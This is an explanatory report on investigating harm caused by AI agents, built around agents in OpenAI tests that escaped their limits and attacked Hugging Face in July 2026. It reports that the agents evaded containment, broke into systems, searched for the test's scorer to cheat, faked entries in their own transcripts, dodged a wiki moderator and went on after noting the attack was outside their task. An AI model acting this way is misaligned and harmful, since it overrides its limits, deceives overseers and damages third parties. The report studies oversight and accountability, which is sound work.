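# Investigating harms caused by AI systems: scope, discovery and compulsory powers

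## Who investigates an AI system's harmful behaviour, and what they need

People who investigate harm from an AI system try to establish what the system did, why it did so, and what its makers or users could have done to prevent it. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the main evidence may be a single conversation. Investigations are more complicated for agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent can run programs, browse the web and log in to other computers. Its actions can hurt people who never chose to use it and leave evidence with several organisations. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides how to test and release it, usually has the most evidence, but a deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own work or services, may have more.

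Much of the current argument about such investigations concerns an incident in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face attack

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had not meant them to communicate this way. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

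In late June agents took administrator control of the server, this time during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full capabilities. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. The next day OpenAI staff discovered the takeover, disconnected the server and preserved its storage. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

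On 8 July agents got past the controls again and reached the public internet. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype drove most of what followed. On 10 July the agents found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to attack the company. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

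Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then its staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. They could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but they did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an internal alert flagged odd behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but nobody yet connected it to the breach. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face's staff had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in their own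 investigation. By comparing findings, the two companies identified the attacker a week after the attack ended. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work involving the prototype's model family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Nearly all of this chronology comes from the company under investigation. Hugging Face's account supports the middle of it, since its staff placed the intrusion over a weekend and 11 July was a Saturday. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The purpose of the attack is also unsettled. OpenAI says the agents searched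 for the test's solutions in order to cheat, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### Who investigates

Six kinds of investigator may take an interest in a case like this, and they want different things from it.

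The developer nearly always investigates first, because it holds the records and can switch the model off. Its staff want to contain the behaviour, repair the safeguards that failed and explain themselves to customers. They also have to consider lawsuits. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response, and the security company CrowdStrike assisted them. A developer can order its own employees to cooperate but not outsiders, so on 20 July OpenAI depended on Hugging Face's willingness to compare records.

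A developer may also invite outsiders to investigate. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' conduct. Such outsiders mostly want to know why a model behaved as it did, and they have no power to compel anything. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI gave the two groups about 1,300 agent transcripts and arranged conversations with staff. Their work also illustrates scope, which means the events, dates, systems and questions that an investigation may or must examine. Wijk and colleagues had a scope of 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May incidents, and they spent most of their effort on the last week of that period.

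Regulators enforce the rules that apply to an industry. In the United States, each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. These officials want to know whether anybody broke the law, and they usually have a compulsory power, meaning legal authority to require documents, testimony or access, backed by a penalty or court order. On 3 August 2026, 15 states called on OpenAI to explain itself, without legally requiring an answer (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama went further and announced a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's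 for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena, as Baker reported in November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Legislators investigate to write better laws and to make a company's conduct public. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. The Deccan Chronicle reported that he asked 16 questions, requested documents by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details of the incident. A letter like this carries no penalty by itself, but a committee of Congress can follow it with a subpoena. According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee's chairman had already subpoenaed OpenAI on an unrelated subject, to see what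 it had told other governments about content moderation.

Courts become involved when somebody sues or prosecutes. In an American lawsuit, the parties, rather than the judge, gather the evidence. They can demand documents and sworn testimony from each other and subpoena outsiders, and the judge can punish a refusal. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, gives both sides these powers. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The allegations remain untested, and an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

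A safety board is a public body that investigates accidents to find their causes and prevent future ones, without assigning legal blame. The best-known example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates air crashes and can subpoena records and witnesses. Some proposals would create a similar body for AI.

These aims conflict. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs frank accounts of mistakes, but an attorney general can use the same accounts to seek a penalty. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to say less to everyone, including the outsiders it has invited to investigate.

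### What evidence they need

Five kinds of evidence matter most when an agent causes harm.

| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: the stored record of each agent's run, including its actions and sometimes its written reasoning | What the agent did, in what order, and what reasoning text it generated on the way | The developer for internal tests; the developer, the deployer or both for a product in use |
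| Tool and network logs | Which programs the agent ran, which outside systems it reached, and when | The developer and deployer, but also cloud providers, platforms and victims |
| Model weights | Whether the behaviour recurs when somebody runs the model again | The developer, unless it has published them |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | The developer |
| Staff testimony | Who knew what, and why they acted or held back | Current and former employees of the developer, the deployer and their contractors |

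*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as dangerous material in the training data; contextual factors, such as hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as the agent misunderstanding a request. Investigators may be able to find a hidden instruction from a transcript alone, but a fault in training is harder to see there. This is one reason the framework calls for documentation of the system and access to it, as well as logs of what the agent did.

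In the July case, for example, OpenAI's staff went back through the training runs behind the models and found a task in which an agent, whose job was to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour. Nobody could have learned that from the transcripts of the attack alone.

Investigators also need testimony from the people on call. Records can show that an alert arrived on 27 June and that the test carried on, but only those people can explain why they thought it safe to continue and what information would have changed their minds.

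Weights matter because a transcript covers one run, and investigators may want to know how often the behaviour occurs or whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR staff want independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, work from complete transcripts, interview employees and search the training data for similar incidents. METR thinks it would be better still to run experiments that remove part of the training data to find out how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. Only OpenAI could grant such access to the prototype that drove the attack, because it had never released the model.

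Of the items an investigator needs, logs are the most likely to be held by others as well as the developer. A third-party holder is an organisation that has relevant records but is not the target of the investigation, such as a cloud provider, a platform, a testing contractor or a victim. For example, Hugging Face's staff had their log of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not help compile it. An investigator can use a record like that to check the developer's account as well as to add to it.

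Investigators also need tools to analyse the material they obtain. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse their log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues relied on generous access to OpenAI's models to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. A public authority that obtains this much material by subpoena will need comparable tools, or will have to examine only a sample.

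### Where investigations run into difficulty

Anyone investigating an AI system's harmful behaviour has to decide how far to look. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's agents had been getting around their limits since at least May, and their training may have encouraged them to do so.

Investigators need a way to find harm that nobody reported. The public first heard of this attack from its victim. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

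Investigators also need a way to obtain records that others hold. In this case, the relevant records are spread across OpenAI, Hugging Face, the cloud platform Modal (where agents misused a customer's application) and a storage company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". None of them has to hand over records just because an investigator asks.

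## Investigations whose terms are set by the company under investigation

In a commissioned investigation, a company invites outsiders to examine its conduct and sets the conditions. These usually include terms of reference (a written statement that fixes the scope) and rules about what the outsiders may see and publish. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack is a good case to study because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publicly describe the main terms. Readers can therefore trace many of the gaps in the findings to specific conditions.

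### The agreement of 29 July

Three people did the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, eight days after the company announced that its agents had carried out the attack, and started work in its offices that evening. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement limited them to seven questions:

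1. Which models took part in the attack between 26 June and 13 July, whether OpenAI used them internally or only tested them, and whether it had meant to release them.
2. What prompts and instructions the agents received.
3. What the agents did, in sequence.
4. What reasoning the agents generated, and how it changed during the incident.
5. Whether the agents took active steps to conceal their actions.
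6. Whether different copies of the models collaborated significantly, and how.
7. Whether the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test, contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The request was reasonable and the answer was informative. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. However, investigators who are allowed to examine the test but not the training are likely to find most of their causes in the test.

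The other six questions resemble ones METR published a day earlier, on 28 July, in a proposal for investigating serious incidents. METR's list was longer, according to The Decoder's summary.

| Question in METR's proposal | Position under the agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and in what conditions | Included |
| How the agents' reasoning changed during the incident | Included |
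| Whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another | Included |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly included: the investigators could note which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, but not judge how well its safeguards worked |
| Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| Whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour | Excluded |
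| Whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the causes | Excluded |

The agreement also did not let the investigators examine the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so they had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

These exclusions also left some of the permitted questions only partly answered. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted work from one another so readily. Wijk and colleagues recorded the remark but could not follow it up, because training was outside their scope. They also could not investigate whether the unreleased prototype would have influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

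OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts support the end date, since the agents lost access to Hugging Face at about that time. But the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran the package server. The investigation's scope excluded these later compromises. The start date made little practical difference, since virtually every transcript the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later.

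### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board that agents had improvised on the package server. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million message-board entries, though the entries arrived late on the final day, 31 July. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing. OpenAI invited them back.

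On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data so they could check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted and said that collecting everything would take substantially more time.

During the visit of 5 and 6 August, OpenAI explained that staff had found the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of these among their 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a much larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

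OpenAI invited the investigators back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time the selection rule was simple and visible. It included every agent of the two models whose transcript for 7 to 13 July mentioned the main message board. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that produced them. They estimate that their final collection covers just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

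The extra material changed what they thought had happened. "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others, but when they had only the smaller set they believed it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They also did not discover until mid-August that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, which affects how far anyone can trust such records. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI.

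A report based on the two planned days would therefore have missed most of the attack. The investigators would have warned readers that it might be incomplete, but they could not have known what was missing.

### Money, tools and the missing model

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimated was worth roughly $400,000. METR's standard policy forbids such payment but allows free model use.

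The credits are a smaller problem than the sum suggests, because the investigators spent them on the investigation. Their heavy reliance on the company's tools matters more. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Nobody could read more than a small part of them in six days, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work, and over the three visits it raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

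Wijk and colleagues report that their analysis agents missed data and invented differences between datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case described a deceptive attempt to alter a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators spot-checked the work but admit that they often had to defer to it. With a month on site they could have checked far more by hand, but they would still have needed AI to search the material.

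The investigators could not run the prototype behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could describe what the prototype had done but not test what it would do in the same situation or a slightly different one. Even if OpenAI had allowed them to ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, they would have had no good way to find out.

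### OpenAI's right to edit

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the high-level scope and terms. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the removals, and the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The effect of these terms is most visible in the quotations. The confidential version that the investigators gave OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, and part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts. The investigators made changes in response to its comments on structure,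 emphasis and tone. They exchanged drafts with OpenAI between 1 and 24 August.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much OpenAI's editing rights altered the report. The published text contains plenty that a company would rather not see in print, including an explanation of why the agents attacked that differs from OpenAI's, and examples of agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task and carrying on. These would have been obvious things to cut if OpenAI had used its rights to protect its reputation. But only the investigators and OpenAI know what the earlier drafts contained, so readers have to take the statement at the top on trust.

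### The critics, and the investigators' answer

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI "dictated the terms" of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research and a colleague of one of the investigators, told the newspaper that the inquiry covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure was better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such restrictions. She said that nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders still get access to their systems.

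Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 9 September, the same day as Senator Hawley's. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused anything they requested. He also asked whether the two organisations had received data about agents' posts on an abandoned German website, and gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer.

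Parts of this criticism need correcting. The agreed period was eighteen days, not a week, although the critics are right that nearly all the data came from the last seven days. The published report already contained answers to some of Blumenthal's questions. OpenAI did not meet the investigators' broader request of 3 August at the time, but it supplied most of what they asked for in a revised request ten days later. It never gave them the prototype. As for the website, the investigators' final set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used one message board on OpenAI's server, so it would not have included an agent that posted only elsewhere.

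Shlegeris' objection is harder to answer. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the weeks the investigation did not cover.

Some critics went further and argued that the investigators should have refused these conditions or publicly withdrawn, and that nobody should call the result independent. But withdrawal would have left the public with OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and little means of questioning it. A refusal also would not have produced the data that showed how poorly the original selection of transcripts represented the attack.

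Wijk and colleagues had anticipated much of this in their report. They were open about the exclusions, and they credited OpenAI with inviting them back twice and sharing more data each time, which they said greatly strengthened the work. The record supports this. OpenAI granted requests for more days, more transcripts and more computing capacity, but the seven questions and the dates stayed the same. Both invitations followed a draft in which the investigators had written that their data was incomplete. OpenAI may have wanted a better report, but the sequence suggests that the right to publish limitations gave the investigators some bargaining power.

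They also explained why they had not pushed harder. They knew while drafting the report that they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions.

The worry is reasonable, because nothing obliged OpenAI to invite anybody. But if it is right, readers should also be more cautious about commissioned investigations in general. An investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording, and readers cannot tell by how much. Later events do not settle whether candour reduces access. OpenAI worked with METR again after the report came out, but on narrower terms than METR wanted.

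### Which terms limited the findings most

One way to rank the terms is to imagine that OpenAI had relaxed only one of them.

Without the editing rights, readers would have had at least seventy more extracts from the agents' reasoning and some technical detail about the prototype. This material would have made the conclusions easier to check but, if the statement about redactions is accurate, would not have changed them much.

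Letting the company under investigation select the data is dangerous because the selection can look complete to people who have nothing to compare it with. The investigators here discovered that the transcripts were incomplete only because they could check them against a separate record, the full message board. OpenAI then supplied the rest, so the damage was mostly temporary. Investigators with a shorter visit or no second source might have published conclusions based on only 30 per cent of the activity without realising it.

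If the investigation had covered a wider range of dates, it would have included the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the earlier message boards, and the public would have learned much more about how serious the incident was. The investigators could still only have described what the agents did, not where the behaviour came from or whether OpenAI's remedies would stop it.

The choice of questions therefore limited the findings most, because extra time or data would not have brought the excluded topics into the investigation. Those topics are the ones that matter for preventing another attack, and the ones on which an outside check would be most valuable. For example, OpenAI has said it found a training task that rewarded similar behaviour, but nobody outside the company has examined whether that task was a major cause or one of many.

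The best defence of the narrow questions is that somebody had to establish basic facts quickly. METR itself had suggested narrower early inquiries, and this one produced a 91-page report within a month. The July terms will be easier to defend if OpenAI allows a fuller inquiry to follow.

### Voluntary pledges since September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same, with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external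 auditor and a board committee.

Anthropic was the first to publish detailed terms. Under an arrangement it announced on 15 October, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model designs.

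These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI in July, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

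Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

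The public evidence does not show who is right. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and praised how forthcoming they were. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to talk that freely in future commissioned investigations.

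Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these agreements vary a good deal.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
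|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with access close to that of internal risk assessment staff | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Checkpoints (saved versions of a model), records and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | Not set out in detail |
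| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

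Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a contractor than an investigator because it will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from misquotation and gossip. In an investigation, it would also make it difficult to report an employee's statement that contradicts the official account, because OpenAI would decide whether to confirm that statement.

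Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised these restrictions and OpenAI's power, in many cases, to approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent company and The New York Times are both suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms themselves are not in dispute. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. METR had argued in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

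The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements as credible work that OpenAI accepted voluntarily, but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, which thezvi finds plausible. If so, a company can meet the accord's promise of outside scrutiny while still deciding what the outsiders examine and whom they interview.

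None of the November agreements provides for an investigation of the July attack. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, giving Hugging Face as its example, but the agreed work concerns a single training run. As of December 2026, OpenAI has not announced any commissioned inquiry into what its agents did to its own systems after 13 July, or into the training questions it excluded on 29 July.

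## How far an investigation should go beyond the reported harm

OpenAI fixed the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation at seven questions and eighteen days. Investigators with a free hand would still have had to stop somewhere, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small fraction of those OpenAI ran that summer. They could have followed any of four rules, listed here roughly from narrow to wide:

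1. The event rule: examine only the harm that somebody reported.
2. The causes rule: examine the event and whatever led to it, including training, safeguards and staff decisions.
3. The model rule: examine everything the same model did, in any setting.
4. The behaviour rule: examine the same kind of behaviour in all the developer's systems, whichever model is responsible.

The wider rules do not automatically include the narrower ones. An investigator applying the model rule could read every transcript a model produced without asking how the developer trained it.

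### What each rule would have covered in summer 2026

The attack of 11 to 13 July was one of several episodes. On 19 July agents used a known flaw in the Linux operating system to take control of a machine that ran OpenAI's package server. The same day, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. They used these to gain administrator access again and then took over the cluster.

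Agents had also been posting on DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, they began on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped after 2 July. When they detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was also accessed on 18 June.

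| Episode | Event rule | Causes rule | Model rule | Behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, up to 19 July | No | No, because it came after the attack | In part, because a different model did some of it | Yes |
| Wiki posts, May to July | No | Only if they helped to cause the attack, for example through training | Only if the prototype or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them | Yes, if the terms include unsanctioned posting |
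| Medicare access, 18 June | No | Only if it helped to cause the attack | Only if one of those two models was responsible | Yes, if the terms include unauthorised access to outside systems |

The causes rule misses the compromise of OpenAI's systems because it covers only what led to the reported harm. OpenAI says the activity against its own infrastructure was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. That may be true, but the chain continued afterwards, since the agents of 19 July used material left over from the earlier activity. Anyone drafting terms under this rule should include consequences as well as causes.

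Under the model rule, the scope of an investigation depends largely on what counts as the same model. OpenAI says the different model of 19 July belongs to the same family as its Astra model but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If the terms had named only the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, investigators would have had to stop when a third model picked up the keys.

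The behaviour rule's scope depends on how somebody describes the behaviour. "Using outside systems without permission" includes the wiki, but "breaking into other organisations' computers" probably doesn't, because anybody could edit the wiki.

### Reasons to stay close to the event

A narrow investigation is quicker and cheaper. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. The tests that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, and at the same rate 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million. This estimate is crude. Simple searches could lower the cost by ruling out many transcripts, but the model rule would raise it by bringing in everything the two models did elsewhere.

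Transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, include conversations with customers. The July transcripts came from internal tests, so investigators could read them without opening private chats. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to limit an investigation of a developer's products, whose users may have discussed their health or marriages with the model, but only a weak reason to limit an investigation of its tests.

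A wide investigation may also be unfair to the company. A company can come under wide scrutiny simply because its victim was good at detecting intruders, while a competitor with a similar record escapes. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. And if an inquiry into one attack can expand to everything the company has built, the company has a stronger reason to keep quiet from the start and not to report the next incident.

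Finally, investigators who follow the event rule can finish and publish once they have established what happened and who did it. Investigators looking for a kind of behaviour have no clear stopping point, because they can always search another month of records.

### Reasons to go further

Reported events are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because somebody has to notice a harm before it can be reported. Hugging Face had security staff and detailed logs. DSEWiki had a moderator who cleaned up the agents' posts as spam, and the public learned of them only in September, from independent researchers known as the Nightingale Collective. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. An investigator who looks only at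 reported harm will miss cases that the victims did not notice.

The developer's assurances may not supply the missing information. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July OpenAI confirmed its models had broken into four accounts at four services, but said it had identified nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The wiki posts had stopped four weeks earlier. The statement may have been accurate, because posting on an old wiki is far less serious than breaking into a company. But it addressed only severity and scale, and people also wanted to know whether this kind of thing had happened before.

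On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, agents in a different OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July incident. Investigators would leave the May incident out under the event rule, and under a strict reading of the causes rule. But it involved the same company's service and the same kind of stolen access, so anyone trying to work out whether the July attack was a one-off would want to know about it.

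An investigation should also go further because the cause may lie in training. OpenAI reports that the prototype's agents were trained while agents could use the unintended message board and reach the internet. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. If training taught the prototype to do this, every copy would have learned it, whatever its task, and perhaps other models trained the same way would have too. Even a thorough description of one attack would not show how far the problem had spread.

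The model rule fits agents badly, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that rules built around individual models or systems are likely to miss risks that arise when people use agents in real settings. In one experiment they describe, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. With better models and oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The paper's main subject is the European Union's AI Act, but investigators face the same problem. Even when they know which model was involved, they still need to know what tools it had, who could influence it and what its task was.

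The main disagreement is over whether the reported event was an isolated failure or part of a pattern, which investigators seldom know at the start. The public may wait a year for basic facts if investigators begin with the widest scope, but investigators who commit to the narrowest may never find out whether there was a pattern. It makes more sense to start with the event and its causes and widen the scope when the evidence justifies it, which requires that somebody have the authority to do so.

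### How American agencies widen an investigation

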